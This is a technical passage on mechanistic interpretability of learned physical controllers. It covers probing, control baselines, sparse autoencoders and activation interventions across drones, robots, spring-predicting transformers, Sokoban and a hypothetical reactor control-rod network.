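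Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, had a language model write controllers as short Python programs. A simulator scored each program, and the language model received the best ones as examples to improve on. After around 10,000 programs, one run found a solution for a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. If the pendulum is more than half a radian from upright, the program pushes as hard as it can in the direction of motion. Otherwise it applies a simple correction based on angle and speed.

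The rule is easy to justify physically, because pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy, and the pendulum needs energy to reach the top. But energy appears nowhere in the program. The search kept the rule because it scored well, and Bosio and Mueller supplied the physical reason when they read it. Likewise, if a program moved the partly inserted control bank, its rule would be completely transparent, but the reader would still have to connect it to rod worth.

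### Building the physics in

Another option is to design the controller so that it has to compute a physical quantity at a known point. *Efficient Knowledge Transfer for Jump-Starting Control Policy Learning of Multirotors* (Rehberg, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) does this for drones with four or six rotors. Its controller has two networks. One learns by reinforcement which overall force and torque the drone needs, and the other converts them into a thrust for each motor. Many other learned drone controllers go straight from the drone's state to motor commands.

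The allocation network chooses between actuators. A standard six-rotor drone has six thrusts to set but can independently control only four quantities, the total thrust and three torques, so many combinations of thrusts have the same result. Rehberg and colleagues trained the network to copy an optimiser that stays within the motors' limits while keeping the thrusts small and the resulting force and torque close to those requested. The reason for preferring one combination is therefore explicit in the optimiser's objective.

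The division also makes it easier to test the allocation network separately, by comparing the requested force with the force its thrusts would produce. For the standard four-rotor drone, the network's thrusts differed from the optimiser's by 0.12% of the thrust range on average and by 2.7% at worst. For the standard six-rotor drone, the figures were 0.6% and 9%, and the worst errors were far larger for two less conventional designs. A simpler version that ignored the motors' limits was almost exact.

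The force-and-torque network depends less on how the motors are arranged, so it can be reused. When Rehberg and colleagues began training with a network from a drone with a different number of motors, they needed about 49% less simulated experience for four-rotor drones and 65% less for six-rotor drones. This suggests the network had learned something about moving a rigid body that carries over between designs. But they did not try the same transfer with undivided networks, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from the division.

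The physical label on the values passed between the two networks is not entirely reliable either. Rehberg and colleagues report that the force-and-torque network learns to compensate for the allocation network's errors. If the allocation network delivered only 95% of every commanded force, the force-and-torque network would learn to output about 5% too much. Its output would then be a command that produces the right force with this particular allocation network, rather than the force itself.

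A reactor version could have one network turn the power target into a change in reactivity and a second divide that change between the banks. An observer could then see how much reactivity the controller requested and whether the banks delivered it. If the second network copied an optimiser that minimises rod travel, its preference for the steeper bank would come from the objective the engineers wrote, and would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about rod worth. The first network would still have to learn how much reactivity each power target requires, and it would be as hard as before to explain why it requested a particular amount.

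## Encoding: whether a physical quantity can be read from the network

Attributions and surrogates use only a controller's inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish a rule about position from a calculation of worth when both always produce the same outputs. A network that calculates worth must hold the result somewhere in its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. A probe is a small model that predicts a quantity, such as a bank's worth per step, from those activations.

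If the probe succeeds, the activations encode the quantity, meaning that someone could work it out from them. But the quantity can be easy to work out from the activations even if the network never computed it.

### How a linear probe works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs for which the true value y of the quantity is available.
2. Record the activations z at one layer and one point in the text.
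3. Fit a linear regression that predicts y from z.
4. Test the regression on cases that played no part in the fit.

The prediction is

ŷ = w · z + b

where w contains one weight per activation and b is a constant. The fit chooses the values that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise. The score on the test cases is

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

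A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average ȳ scores 0. Researchers often probe every layer. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which applies the method to a robot policy, collects activations from all layers.

A probe has to be tested on positions that were not used to fit it. A layer of the reactor network has roughly a thousand activations, while a bank has only 181 positions, so a probe has enough weights to match almost any set of values on the positions used to fit it.

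Where in the text the quantity is read also matters. In the reactor network, the natural place is the end of the prompt, before the command begins. Later text includes the chosen bank's movement, and anyone can estimate the bank's average worth from that movement and the power target.

### Worth is a simple function of position

Researchers prefer linear probes because a powerful probe could learn the worth curve by itself and apply it to any activations that contain the position. But if the prompt contains the position, even a linear probe may succeed this way. The table shows how much of the variation in a bank's idealised worth per step is explained by a linear regression on various functions of position.

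| What the regression receives | Variation in worth explained |
|---|---|
| Position | 0% |
| Position and its square | 92% |
| Powers of position up to the fourth | 99.9% |
| Distance from the middle of the core | 98.6% |

A linear probe given only position can't predict worth, because the worth curve rises and falls symmetrically. But a network that processes a number usually produces many curved functions of it, and a linear probe can combine these to closely approximate the worth curve. The last row shows why this makes a physical principle hard to identify. The position rule uses only the distance in that row, yet a probe would read worth from it almost perfectly.

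Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty in their orbit experiments, because a linear probe could recover much of the gravitational force even from their curve-fitting network.

A probe would be nearly useless for the reactor network trained from two starting positions, because bank 2's worth per step is always either about 1.94 times the average step or 0. Any activation that differs between the two starts predicts this worth perfectly, even if it only labels which half of the records to imitate.

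### Random labels, untrained networks and raw inputs

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check on whether the probe itself does the work. They gave the inputs random labels, trained a second probe to predict those, and subtracted its accuracy:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

In a test on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. For continuous quantities such as worth, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the cases and reports 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task).

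*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. When each distinct word was assigned a random part of speech, the paper's probe still predicted 74% of the labels correctly, even though other tests suggested that it could learn little by itself. Activations that identify each word may be enough for the probe to look up its random label.

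In the reactor case, the control fails in the other direction. A probe can easily predict the true worths from position because they vary smoothly, but it cannot predict shuffled worths at new positions because they vary irregularly. Selectivity would therefore be high even in a network that encodes only position.

A second control applies the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) did this for a policy that builds molecules step by step. On 32,054 molecules, the trained network scored 0.586 for drug-likeness and the untrained network scored 0.581. For every property tested, the untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one, and it scored slightly higher for molecular size and weight. Only the trained policy could build useful molecules, so training had achieved something that these probes did not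 measure.

Untrained networks do well because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even with random weights. Trained networks can still do substantially better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for activations that detect particular features, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The untrained versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68, and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84.

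The third control fits the probe to the raw inputs instead of the network's activations. In a reactor whose rods all have the same strength, powers of position already explain 99.9% of worth, so the activations can hardly do better. No control can make the probe informative in that reactor, so the test needs different cases.

### Equal positions, different worths

The most useful cases are those in which position alone doesn't determine worth. If rod strength varies and the prompt states it, worth per step is the strength multiplied by the value of the worth curve at the bank's position. At step 120, a bank with ordinary rods has 1.5 times the worth of an average step, and a bank with rods twice as strong has 3 times. A probe that picks up only position gives the same output for both. It is also useful to compare banks with equal worth at different positions, such as an ordinary bank at step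 120 and a bank 1.5 times as strong at step 135.

A high R² on such cases would still not be enough. Suppose half the banks are ordinary and half are twice as strong, with positions spread evenly. A probe that adds a function of position to a function of strength, without multiplying them, explains 92% of the variation, but it assigns a fully withdrawn strong bank half the worth of an average step, when the true value is zero. A more informative measure is how much of the remaining 8% a probe explains at combinations of position and strength left out of the fit, compared with the same probe on an untrained network. The comparison is needed because random layers also mix their inputs in ways that resemble multiplication.

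*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version of the shuffling control that would suit this experiment. Its probes predict whether an activation from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from an activation's position in the reasoning alone. The control therefore shuffles the true labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent control for the reactor would shuffle worths only among banks at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before but removes the information about strength.

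It would also help to fit the probe on bank 1 and test it on bank 2. Success would suggest that the network represents both banks' worths in the same way, which we would expect if a single mechanism computes them.

### States, parameters and laws

A probe can test for three kinds of physical information. A state, such as the position of a bank or the speed of a robot, changes as the system runs. A parameter, such as rod strength or the mass of an object, stays fixed during a run. A law relates states and parameters, as the formula for worth does, and still holds for combinations that were not in the training data.

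Researchers have used probes to read many states and a few parameters from learned controllers. Evidence of laws is much harder to get, because a law is a relation between quantities, not a value that can be read at a given moment. At best, a probe can show that the law's result can be read from the network for new combinations of values, and that neither the raw inputs nor the probe itself can account for this.

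### Parameters in a robot hand and a drone

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) contains an early and fairly careful probe of a controller. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train networks to turn a plain block or a Rubik's cube in a simulated hand. The cube's size, its mass and the strength of gravity varied between runs, and the networks never received these values. But each network had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that it updated at each step and carried forward, so it could gather information by handling the cube.

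The probe, a small neural network with 64 hidden units, used the contents of the memory to predict whether a parameter was above or below its average. The researchers tested it in new environments with newly drawn values. At the start of a run it did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size, but only to between 50 and 60% for its mass. Another version of the probe predicted which of eight ranges the size fell in. Identifying the right range takes 3 bits of information, and the memory supplied about 0.9 bits within five seconds.

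Accuracy starts near chance, so the probe can't be succeeding without information from the run. A comparison with an untrained network is still needed, because a random recurrent memory also retains traces of past inputs. OpenAI compared four stages of training, and accuracy for cube size rose from 68% to 83% as the training environments became more varied. This suggests that training matters, although a more skilful hand may also move the cube in ways that reveal more about it.

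The memory of the block-turning policy contained more information about mass than that of the Rubik's cube policy. OpenAI's explanation is that the first policy tosses the block, so mass affects what it should do, whereas the second turns the cube more deliberately. If that is right, a controller retains information about a parameter to the extent that its task requires it. The reactor network's task requires knowing how far to move a bank, but it is much less clear that it requires knowing which bank is better.

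In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) read a physical quantity from a network that more closely resembles the reactor network because it was trained by imitation. They trained 1,000 controllers, each for a different simulated four-rotor drone, and then trained one network with only 2,084 weights to imitate them all. This network had to infer from the flight itself how each drone responded. A linear probe on its memory predicted the ratio of maximum thrust to weight with an R² of 0.949 on a held-out fifth of the data.

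The probe is unlikely to have memorised individual drones, even if flights by the same drone appeared in both parts of the data. The network's memory consists of 16 numbers, so the probe had only 17 adjustable values for 1,000 drones. A more serious concern is that much of the ratio might be recoverable from the network's inputs, which include its own previous motor commands. A hovering drone with a ratio of 2 uses half its maximum thrust, and one with a ratio of 4 uses a quarter, so a running average of those commands might be enough to estimate the ratio. Comparing the result with a probe fitted only to recent commands would show how much the network's memory adds. Either way, the result shows that a network can learn to encode a physical parameter through imitation alone, without being given its value.

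### Walking robots

Successful adaptation does not prove that a controller has identified the parameter that changed. In *CARO* (2026), a four-legged robot keeps walking after its torso mass suddenly doubles from 5.6 to 11.2 kg, although training never added more than 3 kg. Its controller has no component that estimates the payload. It responds to how the load shifts the forces on the robot, which may be enough to keep it walking. A probe might still find the mass in the controller's activations, but the robot's success is not evidence that it would.

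In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a walking controller for a humanoid robot that climbs stairs without cameras or a terrain map. The controller can sense the ground only through its effect on the robot's joints and body. During training, a second output had to reconstruct the robot's velocity and the surrounding terrain one step ahead. After training, the researchers removed this output, fitted linear probes to three layers of the controller, and tested the probes in separate environments.

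At the last layer before the motor commands, the probes recovered the robot's velocity with an R² of 0.76, the slope ahead with 0.66 and the full height map with 0.54. They recovered the network's own reconstruction of the terrain much better, with an R² of 0.93 for the slope and 0.92 for the map. The network therefore carries an estimate of the terrain that is sometimes wrong. When a foot first hit a stair, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, while the true value was about 0.3. The reconstructed slope then overshot to more than 0.5 and moved back towards the true value over further steps.

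These are states, and the extra output trained the network to encode them, so the encoding did not come from learning to walk alone. Pan and colleagues put more weight on finding the information in the last layers, which the reconstruction task did not train directly. But a layer with random weights would also pass on much of what it receives. Replacing the last layers with untrained ones and repeating the probe would show whether learning to walk had preserved the terrain information.

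A probe applied at a single moment can also miss information that is spread over time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found that as many recurrent controllers act, their memories settle into stable cycles. The shapes of these cycles reflect how the controllers' behaviours relate to one another.

### Vision-language-action models

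Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They usually start from a model trained on images and text, so they may encode physical facts that did not come from their training as controllers.

The activations of vision-language-action models contain a good deal of information about the state of the scene. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) probed all 33 layers of OpenVLA, an open model of this type, for the truth of 224 statements about objects, such as whether one is on top of another, and 12 about the action, such as whether the robot has grasped something.

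*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) also tested for dynamics. It represented the scene at successive moments as lists of numbers and trained probes to predict the difference between them from OpenVLA's activations. The probes did better than a baseline that used only the input representations, and results from an earlier version of the model hint that this ability grows with training. The paper concludes that OpenVLA contains a world model. However, the next state depends on the action the model is about to take, which its activations must also encode. A probe could therefore use the current scene and the planned action to predict the change itself, even if the network makes no such prediction.

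The better test includes actions that the controller does not take. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a version of OpenVLA on a task with two mugs and saved the simulator's state at 404 moments. From each saved state, they tried the model's own short movement and 31 variations on it, and recorded where the mugs went. They then used three kinds of probe to predict each mug's displacement in held-out runs.

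| Probe | R² for the mugs' displacement |
|---|---|
| Activations only, without the movement | 0.66–0.91 |
| Activations plus movement, added together | 0.80–0.95 |
| Activations multiplied by movement | 0.90–0.98 |

Multiplying lets the predicted effect of a movement depend on the situation, and the improvement shows that this dependence matters. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activations encode "what an action will do to the objects". That conclusion calls for some caution, since a probe given no information about the movement already did well (first row), presumably because the variations resembled the model's own plan.

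The probe may also learn some of the physics itself. The movement enters through the probe, which multiplies it by the activations and learns to predict simulated outcomes from the product. If the activations encode only that the gripper is holding the white mug, the probe can still learn that a held mug moves with the gripper, and that physical knowledge would not come from the network. Fitting the same probe to the true positions and grip state instead of the activations would show how much the network contributes.

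Physical parameters are less prominent in these models. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) probed seven of them for twelve properties of everyday objects. Given the activations for the names of two objects it had not been fitted to, the probe correctly predicted which was heavier about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. It did better at predicting which was more expensive (80%). Friction, size, fragility and deformability were also readable to some degree.

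Xu compared each model with the image-and-text model it was built on, which serves partly as an untrained control. Training on robot data made mass harder to read from the object's name, by 8 percentage points, and easier to read from the camera image by the same amount. So most of what the probe found was probably there before the model controlled any robot. The labels came from a language model's judgements about object names, so the probe reads something closer to the usual weight of a carton of milk than to the mass of the carton in the gripper.

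The models' movements fit that interpretation. In simulation, Xu raised the mass of a milk carton from 32 to 309 grams and changed the instruction to mention a "full carton". Across 13 such tasks, five of six models lifted the heavier objects much as before, with differences no larger than those between repeated runs. The sixth lifted more slowly, but slowed just as much for a light container described as empty.

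### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the quantity that the researcher chose to look for. Sparse autoencoders work without a target. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a network represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts a layer's activations x into a longer list of features f, nearly all of which are zero at any given moment, and then rebuilds the activations as x̂ by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. Training typically minimises

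‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers then look at the situations in which each feature is active and give it a label.

According to Xu's summary of earlier work, the method has found features in robot policies for basic movements, for the meaning of tasks, and for single episodes. The episode-specific features matter here because they look more like memorised cases than general rules. In a reactor network trained from many starting positions, features that each respond to one position would suggest a lookup table. A feature that responds to either bank when that bank is near the middle of the core would suggest something more general. Only tests with rods of different strengths could show whether that feature responds to worth or to distance from the middle.

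## Use: whether the encoded quantity drives the choice

Even if a probe shows conclusively that a reactor network encodes each bank's worth per step, the network may use that number only to calculate distances, or produce it only as a by-product of other calculations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a similar gap between encoding and use in vision-language-action models. Probes could read a model's grounding, the link between the instruction and the scene, with over 99% accuracy, so the paper attributes the model's failures to the later steps that produce the action.

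To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers change its activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and see what happens to the output.

### Removing, copying and adding a direction

Let h be the list of activations at one layer, and let û be a direction, usually the weights of a linear probe scaled to length 1. The reading along û is û · h. For example, if h = (2, 1) and û = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

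Removing a direction tests whether the network needs it. Researchers average the reading over many runs to get m, then set the reading to m in every run:

h′ = h − (û · h − m) û

With m = 1, the toy layer becomes (1.4, 0.2). The reading is now the same for every input, so later layers can't get the quantity from this direction. If the network's choices still depend on the quantity, the network must be getting it from somewhere else. Setting the reading to zero is simpler, but the reading may never be zero in a normal run.

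Copying tests whether the output follows a particular value. Researchers run the network on a second input, called the donor, and transfer the donor's reading to the original run:

h′ = h + (û · h(donor) − û · h) û

If the donor's reading is 3, the toy layer becomes (2.6, 1.8). Researchers can also copy all of a layer's activations, but this transfers everything else in the layer along with the encoded quantity.

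Adding a direction tests whether a push is enough to change the behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v can be a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations in two contrasting conditions, and α sets the strength of the push. Because no donor limits α, a large value can easily push the network far outside its normal range.

A negative result from any of these tests is hard to interpret, because networks often have several routes to the same output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explain 60 to 80% of its variation. A set of such components is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

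### Energy that a network encodes but ignores

A network can encode a quantity without using it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00. They then copied the energy reading from donor runs into other runs and measured the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in energy. The correlation was −0.01, where 1 would mean that the output follows the donor's energy and 0 that it does not. Control tests with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled energies also gave values near zero.

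The network did not need the energy, because the current angle and speed already determine the next state. The same was true of a pretrained fluid-flow model with 158 million weights. Its activations encoded kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but the correlation was only 0.06.

Liao and Cao also trained a new output on the pendulum network's frozen activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends on energy. The correlation rose to 0.97. They conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses a quantity. But the new output was a separate component trained for a task that requires energy, so this result shows only that the information was usable.

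Twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut all encoded the relevant quantity perfectly, so a probe would have passed them all. Under new conditions, however, six failed, with an accuracy of 0.14, while the other six scored 1.00. A score based on copying distinguished the two groups and correlated with accuracy at 0.97, though this correlation is less impressive than it looks because the models fell into two clusters.

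If the training objective determines what a network uses an encoded quantity for, a reactor network trained by imitation should use rod worth to calculate how far to move a bank, because a wrong distance makes the recorded command less likely. It would not necessarily use worth to choose which bank to move.

### How a transformer predicts a spring

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) made the fullest attempt to identify a network's method for solving a physical problem. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, to predict the motion of a weight on a frictionless spring. Each training series listed the weight's position x and velocity v at 65 evenly spaced times, and the network predicted each next pair from the earlier ones. The spring's frequency ω and the time step Δt varied between series, so the network had to infer their effect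 on the motion from the earlier points.

The position changes at the rate v and the velocity at the rate −ω²x. The matrix A, with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0), represents both relations. The researchers considered three textbook prediction methods. Each requires the network to compute a different intermediate, a quantity that is neither an input nor an output.

| Candidate method | How it predicts the next state | Intermediate |
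|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Combines several past states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | Adds up higher and higher derivatives at the last state | (AΔt)ʲ |
| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the last state by a single matrix | e^(AΔt) |

For a spring without friction, the matrix exponential has rows (cos ωΔt, sin ωΔt / ω) and (−ω sin ωΔt, cos ωΔt) and predicts the motion exactly. The other methods are accurate only for short time steps. If ω = 1 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1, it reaches x = 0 after a quarter of a period. A Taylor expansion with three derivatives puts it at −0.23, and the simplest multistep method, which uses only the current rate of change, leaves it at 1. With a time step of 0.1, all three methods agree to within 0.005.

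Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria for deciding that a network uses a method:

1. Its activations encode the intermediate.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some of the activations. Researchers measure this with a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the intermediate.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

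They treat the first two criteria as correlational, the third as weakly causal and the last as strongly causal. They reason that the reverse probe is causal because a network would be unlikely to devote a set of activations to a quantity it didn't use. Calling it causal is generous, since the probe involves no intervention.

They developed the criteria on an easier task, in which networks had to infer w from examples of y = wx. Using the reverse probe, they tried to make each of 25 networks behave as if w were 0.5. This worked fully in 4 networks, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. Some networks had encoded w in a quadratic form, and their outputs split between 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if they had stored w². An intervention can therefore show whether a network uses a quantity and in what form.

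For the spring, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones that the reverse probe generated from each intermediate, then checked whether the network could still predict the motion.

| Frictionless spring | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
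| Most variation in activations explained | 42% | 53% | 78% |
| Networks that still beat guessing after replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The matrix exponential ranked first on every criterion, and replacements based on it worked about ten times better than the next best. When the researchers recalculated the intermediates for a different time step and inserted them into the networks, the predictions followed the new time step most closely with the matrix exponential.

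They had two further reasons to favour this method. First, time steps in the training data ranged up to a full period, where the other two methods break down. Second, when they generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the other methods' intermediates scored about as well on encoding and explained variation as they had in the real networks, so the evidence for those methods could be a by-product of the matrix exponential.

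The result is less specific than the name of the method suggests. The exact next state of a frictionless spring is the matrix exponential times the current state, so any accurate network has to behave roughly as if it applied that matrix. There is also a simple method that the study didn't list:

next x = 2 cos(ωΔt) × current x − previous x

The same rule works for the velocity. A network that used this rule would need only cos ωΔt, which is an entry of the matrix exponential, so it could pass many of the same tests. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use other methods alongside the matrix exponential.

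Adding friction weakened the evidence considerably. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in activations, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter. Yet networks trained only on springs that oscillate before coming to rest could also predict springs with too much friction to oscillate. The networks had evidently learned something general. The study could not identify it, but suggests that they may have used a method outside the list.

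### Later work on networks that predict physics

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, asked which methods a transformer can use. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier in the sequence, takes a weighted average with no negative weights. They show that a single attention head alone therefore can't represent a rule that adds some past values and subtracts others, and its predictions come out too smooth. The rule with the cosine is often of this kind, because it subtracts the previous position. The other layers in a complete transformer could get round this limit. They also found that attention can help reconstruct the hidden part of a nonlinear system's state from past observations.

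A network can have weights associated with physical parameters without having learned the physical law. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) examined a small network trained to fit a damped spring's motion and satisfy its equation. Disturbing the network revealed weights associated with the spring's physical parameters. But when the network predicted the motion beyond its training period, its violation of the equation grew from about 200 to about 132,000 on the paper's scale.

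Adding a direction to a larger model's activations can also change its predictions. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and Mukhopadhyay (2025) studied Walrus, a large model trained on physical simulations. They subtracted its activations in one physical regime from those in a contrasting one, then added the resulting direction to its activations during new runs. This could create or remove vortices, strengthen or weaken diffusion, and speed up or slow down a simulation. Directions from one physical system also worked in others, which suggests they aren't just labels for particular datasets.

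In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), researchers took runs of video generators in which an object rolled left and added a probe's direction for rightward motion to the activations. This reversed the object's motion more often than prompting for rightward motion did. Adding the leftward direction never reversed it, but this is a weak control because the object was already moving left. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports control over a video model's internal representations of physics, but leaves the effect on generated video to future work, so it does not yet show that the model uses those representations.

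### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by reinforcement, with no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

They first used linear probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these readings looked like a plan, with connected paths from boxes to targets. The probes did far better than equivalent probes on the raw board.

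The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction of travel to the square where the long route began. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Layer changed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
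|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route and the agent worked out the rest, which is strong evidence that the agent uses its plan. The readings also appeared at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra time before its first move.

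On the walking levels, random directions had an average success rate of around 30%, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the five directions tried. Some of them evidently worked quite often, so a single random direction would be a poor control.

The two readings concern the agent's own future moves, so they are also closer to commands than worth per step is. A puzzle with many steps gives an agent a reason to plan, whereas the reactor network issues a single command.

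### Making a robot arm slower

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed individual neurons in robot policies. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, with a strength that depends on the input. Researchers can translate this list into the words it makes more likely. Häon and colleagues picked groups of neurons linked to words such as "fast", "slow" and "up", and held each group at a constant strength:

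change in activations = Σ (α − normal strength) × the neuron's list

The simulation experiments tested OpenVLA on ten tasks. On average, the arm moved 28% further with the "fast" group of neurons than with the "slow" group, and 149% further in the best configuration. The standardised effects ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one configuration had a slight effect in the wrong direction. Changing "up" neurons in the late layers had 12 times the effect of changing them in the early layers.

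In tests with a physical arm, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unaltered commands while the researchers recorded what the altered model would have done, so the effect of a slower arm on the task remains untested.

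These experiments show that concepts from language can influence movement, but not that the models calculate with a physical quantity. "Slow" could just make a familiar set of small movements more likely. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a second controller to adjust the neurons throughout a task, rewarding it for both matching the desired concept and completing the task. This may steer robots better, but it is weaker evidence about the original model, because the second controller can learn part of the behaviour itself.

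### A test for the reactor controller

A test of whether worth drives the choice of bank must predict both which bank the network moves and how far. Like the behavioural and probing tests, it needs a new network, trained with varied starting positions and rod strengths in the prompt. This should be feasible, since Lee and colleagues trained their largest model in six hours.

Researchers find a direction for bank 1's worth per step by comparing prompts with the same positions but different rod strengths. At any one position, worth and strength rise together, so the direction might encode only strength. To check, they can repeat the comparison at other positions. On the idealised worth curve, with worth in multiples of an ordinary bank's average step, doubling rod strength adds 1.5 at step 120, 1 at step 135 and nothing at step 180. The reading along the direction should change in those proportions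 if it encodes worth, and by the same amount at all three positions if it encodes only strength.

The test uses the same set-up as the behavioural experiment, with bank 1 at step 120, bank 2 at step 100, ordinary rods in both, and a goal of a 10% cut. A network that picks the bank with the larger worth per step (1.94 for bank 2, against 1.50 for bank 1) moves bank 2 by 9 steps. Researchers then copy in higher readings for bank 1 from donor runs with stronger rods, without changing the prompt. They do this from the end of the prompt onwards, because a transformer can attend to the prompt while it generates the command.

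If the command lists bank 1 first, its first number shows whether bank 1 moves and, if so, how far. The number is 120 if bank 1 stays where it is.

| Worth per step copied in for bank 1 | Bank moved | First number if worth also sets the distance | First number if the direction is only a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 (unchanged) | Bank 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 1.80 | Bank 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 2.10 | Bank 1 | 112 | 109 |
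| 3.00 | Bank 1 | 114 | 109 |

At 3.00, a network that uses worth throughout should move bank 1 by only 6 steps, to 114. The rods' actual worth hasn't changed, so in the simulator this would deliver about 5% of a bank's worth instead of 10%. The network would miss its target by a predictable amount because it calculated the move correctly from a false value.

The network might switch to bank 1 but move it to 109, the full 11 steps that ordinary rods require. This would suggest the direction works as a label, something like "use bank 1", rather than as a physical quantity. Alternatively, the network might keep a second copy of worth for calculating distances. Copying the whole layer from the donor run would help distinguish these explanations, because it would probably change the second copy too.

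As a check, researchers can make the opposite change and halve the reading for bank 2 from 1.94 to 0.97. A network that uses worth should again switch to bank 1, but this time it should write 109, because bank 1's worth hasn't changed.

The network might also keep choosing bank 2 whatever the readings are. Researchers should then look at the probabilities it assigns to commands that move only bank 1. If the most likely of these commands changes from 11 steps to 6, the network uses worth to decide how far to move a bank but not which bank to move, as its training objective would lead us to expect.

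A further control resembles causal scrubbing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as swapping activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. The probing test uses two banks of equal worth, an ordinary one at step 120 and a stronger one at step 135. Copying the reading between them should leave the command unchanged if the direction encodes worth, but would alter it if the direction encodes strength. The exact step numbers would have to come from the simulator's worth curves. The experiment also needs many random directions for comparison, given how often they succeeded in Sokoban.

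### Several explanations can pass

Even a perfect result may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every subset of neurons.

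Two candidate algorithms, tested by intervention, both matched the network perfectly, each in several different places. Many parts of the network could do the whole job alone, and each had several valid interpretations.

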